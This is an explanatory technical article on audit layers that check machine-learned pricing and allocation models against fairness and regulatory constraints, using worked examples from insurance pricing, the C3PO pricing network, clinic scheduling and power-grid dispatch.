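# Audit layers that check learned pricing and allocation models against fairness and regulatory constraints

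## What an audit layer is and what it can be asked to check

An audit layer is separate from the machine-learned decision system it checks. It compares the system's outputs with stated rules, then passes, flags, blocks or corrects each output. The system may quote insurance premiums, approve loans, choose who sees a housing advert or set the output of power stations. The rules may come from a statute, a regulator or the firm's own pricing committee. Before a computer can test a rule, somebody has to rewrite it as a condition with a definite answer, called an encoded constraint. For example, "treat loyal customers fairly" is too vague to test, but it could become "a renewal quote may not exceed the quote the same driver would get as a new customer".

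*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards, regulations or ethical guidelines, which can cover a company's paperwork and working habits as well as its software. An audit layer does only the part of that work that a program can do, often on every decision.

### Learned prices and learned allocations

An airline that sells seat upgrades has to pick a price for each one. A higher price earns more from every buyer, but it also drives some buyers away or across to another class of seat. Subramanian, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Triple-Head Price Optimization (C3PO) Network for Discrete-Choice Models*, write the seller's problem as

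maximise p · q(p, x, Z) over all price lists p in Π.

p is the list of prices, and q is the list of probabilities that a customer picks each product, given those prices, the product features x and the customers' attributes Z. Multiplying p by q gives expected revenue, which is the objective, or the quantity to maximise. The business rules are the constraints, and Π is the feasible set, meaning all the price lists that satisfy them. The constraints here bound each price, fix an order among products and limit the average price. A learned pricing model uses a neural network to compute prices directly from customer and product data, without searching for the best p.

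Allocation problems have the same anatomy. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, study a clinic where patients telephone one at a time. The receptionist must accept or refuse each caller, and choose a physician, without knowing who will ring later. Every refusal carries a penalty, with a larger one for high-priority patients, who tend to call late. Leave out the refusals and the uncertainty, and what remains is a classical assignment problem:

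minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every patient j, and Σⱼ dᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Lᵢ for every physician i.

The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if patient j goes to physician i and 0 otherwise. That match has cost cᵢⱼ and takes time dᵢⱼ, and physician i has capacity Lᵢ. A learned allocation model takes the state of the diary and the caller's details as input and returns a physician or a refusal.

### Training by imitation

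Solving a large optimisation problem afresh for every caller can take seconds or minutes, and a trained model answers in milliseconds. So engineers run the optimiser in advance on many situations, record its answers, and train a model to reproduce them. The optimiser is then the teacher optimiser and the trained model the imitating model. In symbols, training picks the model parameters θ that minimise the average of

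ℓ(π_θ(x), a*)

over the recorded pairs, where x is a situation, a* the teacher's answer, π_θ(x) the model's answer and ℓ a measure of the distance between the two, such as the squared error.

That formula includes no constraints. This matters because the best answer to a constrained problem often lies exactly on a limit. Suppose a car insurer has a premium cap of £1,200. The teacher optimiser charges a risky driver exactly £1,200 because the cap prevents it from charging more. A model that imitates it with errors of £5, as often upwards as downwards, will break the cap for half of such drivers even though its average error is small. The teacher's constraints may also have omitted the rule, in which case even a perfect imitation will copy the teacher's violations. Models that output decisions directly can produce infeasible ones, as Gawas and colleagues note, and developers restore feasibility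 afterwards by projection (moving the answer to the nearest feasible point) or by a rougher correction, which makes the objective modestly worse.

Errors also compound when the model makes a series of decisions. One bad acceptance leaves the clinic's diary fuller than any in the training set, which makes the model's next decision less reliable. The usual remedy is to run the model, collect the situations its decisions lead to, and have the teacher label those too. In the clinic experiments, this helped mainly when the teacher had worked with perfect hindsight. A hindsight teacher is hard to imitate well because its answers depend on later callers whom the model cannot see. Teachers that planned for a range of possible callers produced better models than hindsight teachers or teachers that relied on a single forecast.

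### Five kinds of constraint

An audit layer can test a model's outputs without examining how the model learned. This is enough to check some rules but not others, and the hypothetical insurer can provide an example of each.

Some rules apply to a single decision, such as a rule that no premium may exceed £1,200. Each quote can be checked on its own by testing whether p(x) ≤ 1,200, where p(x) is the premium for driver x. A program can run this test on every quote the insurer has issued, but the results don't show what the model would charge a driver who has not yet applied. An auditor generally needs the model itself to bound the worst-case violation, which is the largest amount by which the model breaks the cap over all permitted inputs.

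Some rules compare two decisions. For example, an insurer may not charge a renewing driver more than it would charge the same driver as a new customer: p(x, renewal) ≤ p(x, new). The insurer's log holds only one of these prices, because no driver is both at once, so the audit layer has to request the other quote itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), a survey, distinguishes auditing, which searches for a witness, such as a pair of inputs that breaks the rule, from verification, which proves that no witness exists within a stated domain. An audit that finds no violation in ten thousand random pairs puts the violation rate below roughly 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but the model could still overcharge every driver in some small class.

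A rule can apply to a batch of quotes, such as a requirement that the average premium over a month be at least £480 so that income covers claims. No individual quote can break this rule. If 5,000 quotes average £476, the insurer is £20,000 short, but the average doesn't show which quotes should have been higher. The average can also be checked during the month, but after three quotes it means very little. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) handles this by setting a burn-in period during which the running average is unconstrained.

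Some checks need a population with a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts differential treatment. Suppose a rule allows the average premiums of two ethnic groups to differ by at most £15. The difference is the group disparity, and £15 is the tolerance margin. Testing the rule requires the quotes, each driver's group, and a decision about which drivers to include, since the same model can pass on last year's applicants and fail on next year's. Quotes don't list ethnicity, and the insurer may never have recorded it. Missing data also limits the bias audits required by New York City's law on automated hiring tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules bar inferred demographic data from these audits, so the racial comparison leaves out applicants who did not state their race.

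The audit's answer is also an estimate. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests whether a yes-or-no model's disparity is at most δ or above it, querying one person at a time until the evidence suffices or the budget runs out. When the true disparity was close to δ, the budget often ran out before the test reached a verdict. The insurance audits in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) therefore have three possible results: pass, fail and insufficient information.

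A rule can govern the process of building a model, for example by banning any use of credit history. If the credit score is an input, an auditor can vary it and see whether the premium changes, which would expose a breach. An unchanged premium is much weaker evidence of compliance, because the developers may have used credit data to choose or tune other variables. Cen and Alur include developers' intentions and the quality of their practices among the things that output testing can miss. Records showing that the developers followed the rule don't guarantee an acceptable premium either, because the same training data can yield many different models.

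| Kind of constraint | The insurer's rule | Evidence needed | Do outputs alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision | Premium at most £1,200 | One quote | Yes, for each quote tested |
| Pair | Renewal quote no higher than new-customer quote | Two quotes for one driver, one of them hypothetical | Yes, for each pair, if the auditor can choose inputs |
| Batch | Monthly average at least £480 | Every quote in the month | Yes, once the month is over |
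| Population | Group averages within £15 | Quotes, protected attribute, a defined population | No, the attribute comes from elsewhere |
| Process | No credit history in model-building | Training data and development records | No, though they can sometimes expose a breach |

### Four definitions of fairness

"Disparity" has several competing definitions. In the formulas below, f(X) is the model's output for a person with features X, A is the protected attribute (0 or 1), Y is the true outcome (such as whether the driver later files a claim), and Ŷ is a yes-or-no decision.

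Demographic parity holds when the average output is the same in both groups:

E[f(X) | A = 1] = E[f(X) | A = 0].

Conditional demographic parity holds when the averages match among people who are alike in their legitimate risk factors R:

E[f(X) | A = 1, R = r] = E[f(X) | A = 0, R = r] for every r.

The result then depends heavily on what R includes. If postcode counts as legitimate, the test will not detect a price gap that follows postcode.

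Equalised odds holds when the decision is right and wrong equally often in both groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for y = 1. Checking either version requires true outcomes, which are known only after the decision, if at all. For example, a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

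Individual fairness holds when similar people get similar outputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′,

where d measures how different two people are and L is a fixed constant. The difficulty moves into d, which somebody has to choose.

Several of these conditions cannot hold together when base rates differ, meaning the true outcome is more common in one group. Suppose the insurer flags likely claimants for manual review. In group 1, 20 per cent of drivers go on to claim, compared with 10 per cent in group 0. The insurer flags 80 per cent of future claimants and 10 per cent of other drivers in each group, so equalised odds holds exactly. The share of drivers flagged is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 24 per cent in group 1 and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 17 per cent in group 0, so demographic parity fails by seven percentage points.

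Tuning cannot remove the conflict. If both groups have the same hit rate t and false-alarm rate e, the gap in their flagging rates is (t − e) times the gap in their base rates. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t = e, and a flag with t = e is no better than chance. The same figures also violate predictive parity, which requires flagged drivers to be equally likely to claim in each group. Two thirds of the flagged drivers in group 1 go on to claim, compared with 47 per cent in group 0. Huang and Hooker conclude that an auditor who tests one criterion while the regulator enforces another can reach the opposite verdict on the same data.

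### Where the layer sits and what it does

An audit layer can first usefully check a model before its release. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish rules that govern training, the finished model before deployment, and results afterwards. They treat when to check compliance as a separate choice, so a regulator might check whether a lender followed a ban on certain inputs only after harm has appeared. They argue for testing the finished model because results depend partly on luck. A lender with a sensible model can still suffer many defaults if the economy worsens. Human decisions often can't be tested this way, since nobody can fully describe a loan officer's policy in advance. But testing a finished model may cost more than counting defaults, and they accept that a regulator short of resources could reasonably prefer to count.

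Once the model is in use, the layer can check each output, and change it if necessary, before it reaches the customer. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) built such a layer for yes-or-no decisions in *Fairness Shields*. For each person, it receives the protected attribute, the model's recommendation and a penalty for overriding that recommendation, and it issues the final decision. In one of their examples, a company is hiring a bilingual team, and the numbers of speakers of the two languages may differ by at most 10 per cent of the team's size. The layer must decide on each candidate before seeing the next. It guarantees that the finished team meets the limit while keeping the total penalty for overrides as low as it can.

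Periodic review of logs comes too late to protect the customers recorded in them, but the reviewer has complete batches and, eventually, true outcomes. This makes it the natural place to check equalised odds. The reviewer may also be from outside the firm. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, external auditors hired by the firm, and third parties, such as regulators or journalists, whom the firm does not hire. Auditors later in that list tend to be more independent but have less access.

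In any of these positions the layer can detect, block or repair a breach, but it can protect the customer only if it acts before the decision takes effect. Suppose the model quotes £1,240 against the £1,200 cap. A detecting layer records the breach, but the customer still sees £1,240. A blocking layer withholds the quote, perhaps until a person has priced the case. A repairing layer sends out £1,200 instead. Repair is easy when the rule is a cap on each price. It is contentious when the rule covers a batch or a population, because it means changing a price or decision that was unobjectionable on its own. *Energy Shields for Fairness* gives the example of two companies that bid equally for advertising space and should each get between 40 and 60 per cent of it. A simple shield does nothing until one company has only 40 of the first 100 slots, then overturns the next decision that goes against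 that company. The energy shield overturns decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the companies' shares so far move away from one half.

### How much the auditor can see

Cen and Alur list four things an auditor might ask for: the training data, the training procedure, the model's skeleton (its structure without the learned numbers), or the trained model itself. Only the trained model determines behaviour, because each of the other three is compatible with many different models. Auditors can have different levels of access to the trained model. With black-box access, they submit inputs and see outputs, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car. At higher levels, they also see the scores behind each decision, and then the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine every output. Full inspection adds the code and the training records. The names for these levels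 are used inconsistently, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that people sometimes say "white-box" when the auditor can see raw scores but not the weights.

Giving auditors more access to a model does not always improve the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and then trained neural networks to estimate each one's demographic parity gap from between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large estimator, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These were toy models with five inputs, so the exact figures will not carry over to a commercial pricing system. The explanation should still apply, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs and can be estimated from outputs alone. The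 result reversed when the task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no decisions then did no better than chance.

Testing a model's scores instead of its decisions can also shorten an audit, but it checks a different property. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore call their score-based tests proxies. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, and the other group splits evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The average scores are identical, but a lender with an approval threshold of 0.6 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second.

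## A pricing network trained on an optimiser's answers

C3PO is a neural network that prices several competing products at once, such as the classes of seat on a flight. Subramanian and colleagues, five researchers at IBM, published it in May 2026. They trained it on the answers of an optimiser that left out most or all of the seller's pricing rules, then added a layer to correct the network's prices to fit those rules. They also measured how far the prices broke the rules with and without the layer, so C3PO is a useful test of built-in repair.

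### The optimiser's prices

Sales records show the prices a seller charged, but not the best prices. The researchers therefore simulated customers whose behaviour followed a formula. They generated 13,000 artificial markets, each with two to six products and 128 types of customer, one for every combination of seven yes-or-no attributes. Given the formula, a program can compute the expected revenue from any list of prices and search for the best list, which becomes the training label. The survey *Optimization Learning* (2025) presents this labelling method as a key feature of the approach, because solving the problem yields a correct label for every input.

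The markets used five families of formula. In 16 per cent of them, customers followed the multinomial logit, which gives the probability of buying product k as

q_k = exp(α_k − βp_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(α_j − βp_j)).

Here α_k is the product's appeal, p_k is its price and β is the customer's sensitivity to price. The 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing. Another 16 per cent of markets used the nested logit, which groups similar products so that they compete mainly with each other. The mixed logit, used in 27 per cent, lets price sensitivity vary between customers. The rest used simpler demand curves. In 27 per cent of markets a one per cent price rise always reduced sales by the same percentage, and in 14 per cent each extra pound reduced sales by the same number of units.

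The multinomial logit shows how easily an unconstrained best price can break a rule. Setting the derivative of revenue to zero gives

p_k = 1/β + R,

where R is the expected revenue per customer at the best prices. R itself depends on the prices, so the program guesses R, computes the prices, recomputes the revenue and repeats until the numbers settle. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on k. If all the products share one β and cost nothing to supply, they should all have the same price, however much more appealing one of them is. With β = 1 and appeals of 1 and 2, both products should cost 2.16. A seller whose rules put business class at least 0.2 above economy would get a label that breaks the rule.

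The code that Subramanian and colleagues print for the multinomial and nested logits takes appeals, sensitivities and product groupings as inputs, but no price limits. For the other three families, they mention nonlinear optimisation but no business rules. This implies that most, and perhaps all, of the labels are the best prices for a seller with no rules to follow.

They do name a possible source of labels that obey rules. When customer behaviour comes from an opaque model, they suggest an older method that can handle "operational, regulatory, fairness, and business constraints", which is their only mention of fairness constraints. The method comes from Subramanian, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Prescriptive Trees via Column Generation*. It builds a pricing policy out of readable rules, such as "weekend shoppers from large households pay £4". A demand model estimates the revenue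 from each past customer at each possible price, and a program then selects rules so as to

maximise Σ_j r_j z_j

subject to Σ_j a_ij z_j = 1 for every customer i, and Σ_j z_j ≤ n.

The variable z_j is 1 if the policy includes rule j, r_j is the revenue that rule j would bring in, and a_ij is 1 if rule j applies to customer i. The constraints limit the policy to n rules and give each customer exactly one price, although the program may leave a customer uncovered at a heavy penalty. A restriction that spans several rules can be added as another linear constraint. For example, if g_j is the amount that rule j adds to the difference between two groups' average prices, the constraint −15 ≤ Σ_j g_j z_j ≤ 15 would keep that difference within £15, at least among the past customers in the data.

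The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of customer features, so the program can't list them all. Column generation solves the problem with a few rules and works out how much revenue would rise if each constraint were loosened slightly. It uses those values to find a missing rule that would raise revenue, adds that rule and solves again. Subramanian, Sun and colleagues ran it on a million records. The C3PO experiments compare C3PO with the 2022 method in pricing tenders for medical devices, but the researchers do not report training C3PO on that method's answers.

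### Two heads, a penalty and a repair layer

C3PO takes as input a customer's attributes and a sample of past prices and revenues from the same market. Its price head outputs a list of prices, and training pushes this list towards the optimiser's. Its revenue head learns to predict revenue from prices. After a warm-up period, training also uses a frozen copy of the revenue head to steer the price head towards prices with higher predicted revenue. The training loss is

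L = L_price + 0.25 L_rev + w L_revmax + 2 L_constr + L_reg.

L_price measures the distance from the optimiser's prices, and L_rev measures the error in predicted revenue. L_revmax falls as the predicted revenue of the proposed prices rises, and its weight w increases from 0 to 0.5 early in training. L_constr penalises breaking the seller's rules. L_reg nudges the prices towards those that economic theory suggests for the product's elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by one per cent.

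The revenue head improves on pure imitation. In real sales nobody knows the best price, so the researchers score the direction of the network's advice. They measure the share of lost sales for which the network recommends a lower price and the share of won sales for which it recommends a higher one. The directional score is the smaller of the two shares, so a network that always recommends an increase scores zero. Averaged across datasets, C3PO scored 0.49, and a version that only imitated prices scored 0.41.

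The penalty competes with the labels. Suppose the optimiser's price is 1.5 and the seller's upper bound is 1.2. If the penalty is a multiple λ of the squared excess over the bound, the network minimises (p − 1.5)² + λ(p − 1.2)² and settles at

p = (1.5 + 1.2λ) / (1 + λ).

The price is 1.30 when λ = 2 and 1.21 when λ = 20, so a heavier penalty brings it closer to the bound but never within it. Other penalty formulas can bring the price within the bound in this one-product case, but none guarantees compliance in markets outside the network's training data. Choosing λ is also difficult. *Self-Supervised Penalty-Based Learning for Robust Constrained Optimization* (2025) reports a trade-off between feasibility and optimality that depends on the penalty coefficient, although the networks in its experiments returned a high percentage of feasible answers throughout.

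The constraint layer follows the price head and makes three passes over the price list. It first clamps each price between its lower and upper bounds. It then works along the product hierarchy, adjusting prices until each product's price exceeds that of the product below it by at least the required amount. Finally, it spreads any remaining violation of the average-price rule across the products.

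Subramanian and colleagues considered building the ordering rule into the network's output instead. The network would output the lowest price and a series of positive increments, so every price list would be in the right order. They rejected this design because bounds and averages become hard to enforce once each price is a sum of increments. They call the three-pass layer a "lightweight heuristic" and list approximate constraint satisfaction among C3PO's limitations. They note that a seller could still project the final prices onto the feasible set afterwards.

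### Violations with the layer off and on

The researchers measured violations on seven datasets. Two came from IBM's clients (airline upgrades and medical tenders), four came from published studies of DVD sales, hotel rooms, Swiss train travel and yogurt, and one was simulated. The table below shows the average size of each violation, excluding cases where it was zero both times.

| Dataset | Rule | Layer off | Layer on |
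|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Bounds | 0.07 (3.3%) | 0.00 (0.0%) |
| Airline | Ordering | 0.00 (0.0%) | 0.08 (18.6%) |
| Tenders | Average price | 0.25 (17.9%) | 0.00 (0.0%) |
| DVDs | Bounds | 1.21 (60.7%) | 0.50 (25.0%) |
| DVDs | Ordering | 0.35 (45.6%) | 0.29 (47.9%) |
| DVDs | Average price | 0.08 (10.7%) | 0.13 (16.8%) |
| Hotel | Ordering | 0.19 (15.4%) | 0.02 (2.3%) |
| Simulated | Bounds | 0.00 (0.0%) | 0.03 (1.4%) |
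| Simulated | Ordering | 0.23 (21.9%) | 0.01 (0.4%) |
| Simulated | Average price | 0.21 (19.5%) | 0.06 (5.4%) |
| Swiss trains | Bounds | 0.02 (1.0%) | 0.00 (0.0%) |
| Swiss trains | Ordering | 0.44 (52.4%) | 0.01 (1.1%) |
| Swiss trains | Average price | 0.00 (0.0%) | 0.02 (4.3%) |
| Yogurt | Bounds | 0.00 (0.2%) | 0.00 (0.2%) |
| Yogurt | Ordering | 0.01 (1.9%) | 0.01 (1.9%) |

The percentages appear to measure the size of a violation relative to the limit, not the share of price lists that broke the rule. For DVDs, the bound violations of 1.21 and 0.50 are about 60.7 and 25.0 per cent of 2, the top of the price range in the training data. These figures therefore don't show how many customers would have seen a forbidden price.

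Subramanian and colleagues say that the layer cuts average absolute violations by more than half, and the figures support this. Averaged over the seven datasets, the violations fell by about 59 per cent for bounds, 66 per cent for ordering and 61 per cent for average price. Nearly all of the improvement in bounds came from the DVD data, where the violation remained large.

The layer was much less successful at eliminating violations. Across the 21 combinations of seven datasets and three rules, the average violation was above zero in twelve with the layer off and in twelve with it on. Switching the layer on introduced ordering violations in the airline's prices, which had none before, and raised the worst bound violation in the simulated data from 0.16 to 0.73. Compliance with the ordering rule hardly changed on the DVD data, perhaps because C3PO had to price 15 products after training on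 at most six. If the required gaps between 15 products add up to more than the distance between the bounds, no price list can satisfy both rules.

Switching on the layer also lowered the directional score from 0.49 to 0.43. C3PO's advertised scores are therefore those of the network without its layer. The revenue results probably also come from the network without the layer, since the researchers report them beside the same scores. On the DVD data, for example, C3PO's prices earned 0.7 per cent less than the best possible revenue, compared with 8.6 per cent less for a fitted multinomial logit. The researchers give evidence for this performance and for the improved rule-keeping, but not for both together.

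None of the three rules involves a protected attribute, and no experiment compares prices between customer groups, so the results don't show whether C3PO could satisfy a fairness rule.

### Why one repair undoes another

Applying the rules in separate passes can fail even with two products. Suppose the network proposes prices of (1.5, 1.7), neither price may exceed 1.2, and the second must be at least 0.2 above the first. Clamping gives (1.2, 1.2), which satisfies the bound but breaks the ordering rule. Raising the second price to restore the gap gives (1.2, 1.4), which breaks the bound again. Repeating the passes alternates between these two results forever, so the prices never satisfy both rules.

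Projection treats the rules together. With C for the feasible set and y for the raw output, it returns

Π_C(y) = the z in C that minimises ‖z − y‖².

In the example, the second price can be at most 1.2, so the first can be at most 1.0. Both raw prices exceed these limits, so the nearest feasible list is (1.0, 1.2).

The airline figures fit this pattern, since bound violations disappeared as ordering violations appeared. The researchers don't explain the change, so this is only a plausible reading.

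Repeated passes can reach the right answer if they split each correction between the prices. For example, an ordering pass that lowers the first price and raises the second by equal amounts turns (1.2, 1.2) into (1.1, 1.3), and clamping then gives (1.1, 1.2). The next round gives (1.05, 1.25) and then (1.05, 1.2). The error halves each round, so the prices approach (1.0, 1.2).

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses a more sophisticated version of this idea as the last layer of a neural network. It splits the constraints into a set of linear equations and a set of simple limits, each easy to project onto, and alternates between the two for a fixed number of rounds. On problems with 1,000 variables, a conventional solver typically took about ten seconds per problem, while the network and its projection took six thousandths of a second. The method requires a convex feasible set,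 meaning any mixture of two permitted answers is also permitted. C3PO's bounds, gaps and average all meet this condition, so exact projection was possible.

Projection cannot help when the rules contradict each other. In the two-product example, the highest feasible average is 1.1, so requiring an average of at least 1.15 leaves the problem with no solution. Someone then has to decide which rule to relax. A firm would presumably drop its own revenue target before a statutory cap, but a layer that treats all rules alike will relax both.

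Enforcing one constraint alone can make a learned model less safe, as a toy driving experiment in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) illustrates. A network copied a driver who sometimes hit a pedestrian stepping suddenly into the road. One constraint limited acceleration, including braking, and another required enough braking to stop in time. The driver's collision rate was 18 per cent. A copy that obeyed only the acceleration limit had a rate of 31 per cent because it could not brake hard enough. Giving both constraints equal weight produced a rate of 14 per cent, and putting pedestrian safety first produced no collisions.

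### Feasible answers that are not the best ones

Even when projection works perfectly, it can miss the best permitted answer. Grontas and colleagues give an example with one variable y and the rule y ≤ x. Without the rule, the best answer is x + 2, and projection moves it to x. The best permitted answer is x − 2. This can happen because the objective has two local minima, and projection moves the answer only to the edge of the permitted region, not to the other minimum.

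With several prices, projection can lose more revenue than necessary even without two dips. Suppose the best unconstrained prices are again (1.5, 1.7), a new rule caps their sum at 2.4, and revenue is ten times as sensitive to the first price as to the second, so that lowering them by a and b loses 10a² + b². Projection picks the nearest allowed prices by taking 0.4 off each, which loses 1.76. Taking 0.07 off the first and 0.73 off the second loses only 0.58, about a third as much.

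Training the network with the projection in place reduces this loss, because the network can learn which raw outputs lead to good projected answers. Grontas and colleagues tested this on a problem with 100 variables and 100 constraints. A network trained with penalties, with its answers projected only afterwards, was on average 2.2 per cent worse than the solver. A network trained through the projection for about the same time was 0.2 per cent worse, and only this network improved with further training. A firm that adds a repair to a finished pricing model, as an outside audit layer would, should therefore expect to give up more revenue than one that trains the model with the repair in place.

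Projection can also be slow. *FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) instead starts from the network's answer and adjusts it step by step to reduce the total squared violation until that total is close to zero. The result is feasible to within a small threshold but may not be the nearest feasible point. During training, a term in the loss discourages large corrections. On convex problems, FSNet's answers were on average within 0.2 per cent of the optimum. Exact projection took about 113 times as long as FSNet when solving problems in batches, but the comparison used a different projection program from the one in *Πnet*, so it does not show that all projection is slow.

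In their tests, some networks trained with penalties achieved a better objective than the true optimum, which is possible only by breaking constraints. An auditor can therefore compare a pricing model's earnings with the most an exact solver can earn under the rules with the same demand model. If the pricing model earns more, it is breaking a rule.

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, handle constraints that are curved, where even convexity may fail. They replace each constraint with a straight-line approximation at the current answer, take a cautious step towards satisfying it, and repeat. For a single violated constraint with violation r and slope J, the step is

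y_new = y − J r / (J² + ε),

where ε is a small positive number that restrains the step. Take the rule y² ≤ 1, a starting point of 2 and ε = 0.3. The answers run 2, 1.264, 1.038, 1.003, getting closer each time but always staying slightly outside the limit.

Small violations remained in the experiment, which steered a simulated vehicle around an obstacle from 100 starting points. The average violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.00004 and the largest was 0.006, compared with 0.0002 and 0.045 for a network trained only with penalties. The equations of motion were harder to satisfy, with a largest violation of 0.058. *FSNet* and *HardNet++* both prove that violations shrink towards zero under stated conditions, but a real program stops after finitely many steps, so small violations can remain.

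A network with a built-in constraint layer therefore still needs a separate audit layer. For 15 products, the audit takes only 45 comparisons: 30 for the upper and lower bounds, 14 for the gaps and one for the average. If a price list fails, the program can project it onto the constraints, withhold it or return the case to a solver, a remedy that power-grid researchers combine with proofs about the worst-case violation.

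### Errors at a limit

Making the copy more accurate does not remove the need for repair. When a rule binds, as the £1,200 cap did for the risky driver, symmetric errors break it half the time, however small they are. Suppose the cap is 100 and the copy charges 100 + e, where the error e follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. When σ = 2, the prices that break the cap exceed it by an average of σ√(2/π) ≈ 1.60. Halving σ cuts this average to 0.80, but half the prices still break the cap. If ten limits bind at once and the errors are independent, the chance of keeping all of them is one in 1,024.

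Developers can make breaches rarer by lowering the target to 100 − m, where m is a safety margin. The chance of a breach then falls to Pr(e > m). Reducing it to one per cent requires m = 2.33σ, or 4.65 when σ = 2, so the seller charges customers at the cap 4.65 less on average. A more accurate copy does help here, because the required margin shrinks in proportion to σ. For a single cap, clamping prevents all breaches and lowers the average price by only 0.80, because it changes only the prices that came out too high. Margins make more sense for constraints that are hard to repair, or that nobody can check until after the decision.

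Another approach, from *Learning for Constrained Optimization* (2018), is to predict which constraints bind and then solve for an answer that meets them exactly. If the model correctly predicts that the price cap binds, the price is exactly 100. But the answer can violate any constraint the model wrongly leaves out.

C3PO largely avoided binding limits in training by simulating markets with elasticities between −3 and −1, where the best price usually lies strictly between the bounds. When customers are less sensitive to price, the best price tends to rise to the cap. With an elasticity of −0.5, for instance, a ten per cent price rise cuts sales by about five per cent but increases revenue by about 4.5 per cent, so an unconstrained seller keeps raising the price. Compulsory motor insurance could well be such a market, in which case C3PO's results on mostly price-sensitive customers would be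 a poor guide to it.

### Errors that differ between groups

A copy can also introduce a group disparity that its teacher did not have. Let b₁ and b₀ be the copy's average errors for two groups. Then

disparity of the copy = disparity of the teacher + (b₁ − b₀).

If the teacher charges both groups the same on average, and the copy charges group 1 an average of £3 more than the teacher does and group 0 an average of £3 less, then the copy charges group 1 an average of £6 more than group 0. An error of £3 on a £500 premium is 0.6 per cent, which most developers would be pleased with. If the groups are the same size, the average error across both is zero.

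Most of the gap can also come from errors on a minority group. If group 1 makes up a tenth of customers, average errors of +£5.40 for group 1 and −£0.60 for everyone else cancel overall but still leave a gap of £6. This could happen if the training data contain few examples of group 1, because the usual loss averages over all customers and hardly changes when the copy does badly on a small group. An auditor should ask for each group's average error, including its sign, and compare the difference between groups with the tolerance margin. A £6 gap is acceptable if the margin is £15 but not if it is £5.

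Repairing a different rule can also change the disparity between groups. In the earlier example, clamping lowered the average price of customers at the cap by 0.80. If every customer in group 1 is at the cap and nobody in group 0 is, the disparity shifts by the same amount. So any correction for group disparities has to come before a final check of the caps, and the auditor has to measure the disparity again after the last repair.

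### Averaging two good answers

Some problems have several equally good answers. *Learning Hard Optimization Problems* (2021) treats each training label as one member of a set of solutions. Suppose a retailer may offer either no discount or a discount of at least 10 per cent, and both choices earn the same from a certain kind of customer. The optimiser might return 0 for half of these customers and 10 for the other half. A network trained on these answers to minimise squared error learns the average, a discount of 5 per cent, which the rule forbids. More data won't correct this, because predicting 5 minimises the error.

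Projection has trouble here too, because 0 and 10 are equally close to 5. The problem cannot arise with C3PO's three rules, because any mixture of two price lists that satisfy them also satisfies them. It can arise with any either-or rule, such as the clinic's requirement that each patient be assigned to a single physician. The developers can reduce the problem by making the teacher break ties consistently, for example by always choosing the smaller discount.

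### Mistakes shared with the teacher

An audit layer that reuses the teacher's constraint code will miss any mistake in that code, although reuse saves work and seems to guarantee consistency. Suppose a law caps a premium at £1,200 including tax, but the teacher's code tests the price before tax. The teacher charges £1,200 before tax, the copy learns to do the same, and an audit layer with the same test passes the quote. With a 12 per cent tax, the customer pays £1,344.

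Changing units can also cause shared errors. Before pricing in a new market, C3PO divides prices by the highest price in the sample of past sales. If that price is £1,000, a cap of £1,200 becomes 1.2. If the highest price in the next sample is £1,100 and nobody updates the 1.2, the cap rises to £1,320, and a check in the same scaled units will miss the error. A separate programmer who works from the legal text and tests the final bill in pounds would have a good chance of catching both mistakes.

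## Power-grid dispatch: proving limits and certifying each answer

Dispatch means deciding how much electricity each power station should produce over the next few minutes. It is an allocation problem like the clinic's, with megawatts to assign instead of patients. A grid operator wants the cheapest mix of output that meets demand exactly and stays within the limits of the plants and transmission lines. Leaving out the lines, the problem is to

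minimise Σᵢ cᵢ pᵢ

subject to Σᵢ pᵢ = D, and 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ for every plant i.

Plant i produces pᵢ megawatts at a cost of cᵢ per megawatt-hour and has capacity Pᵢ, and D is total demand. Suppose demand is 100 MW, plant A can produce 60 MW at £20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B can produce 80 MW at £50. The cheapest option is to run A at full capacity and take the other 40 MW from B, for a total of £3,200 an hour.

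The flow on each line is roughly a weighted sum of what the plants produce and what customers use, so line limits add more linear constraints. US operators treat these limits as soft, so a solution may overload a line but incurs a heavy penalty for it.

### Why train a network for this

US operators solve a dispatch problem every five minutes. A conventional solver is fast enough for that but too slow for simulating many possible futures. According to *Optimization Learning*, simulating one scenario for the next 24 hours requires solving 288 dispatch problems, which takes a solver about 15 minutes, and a useful risk forecast needs thousands of scenarios. A trained network simulates a scenario in about five seconds.

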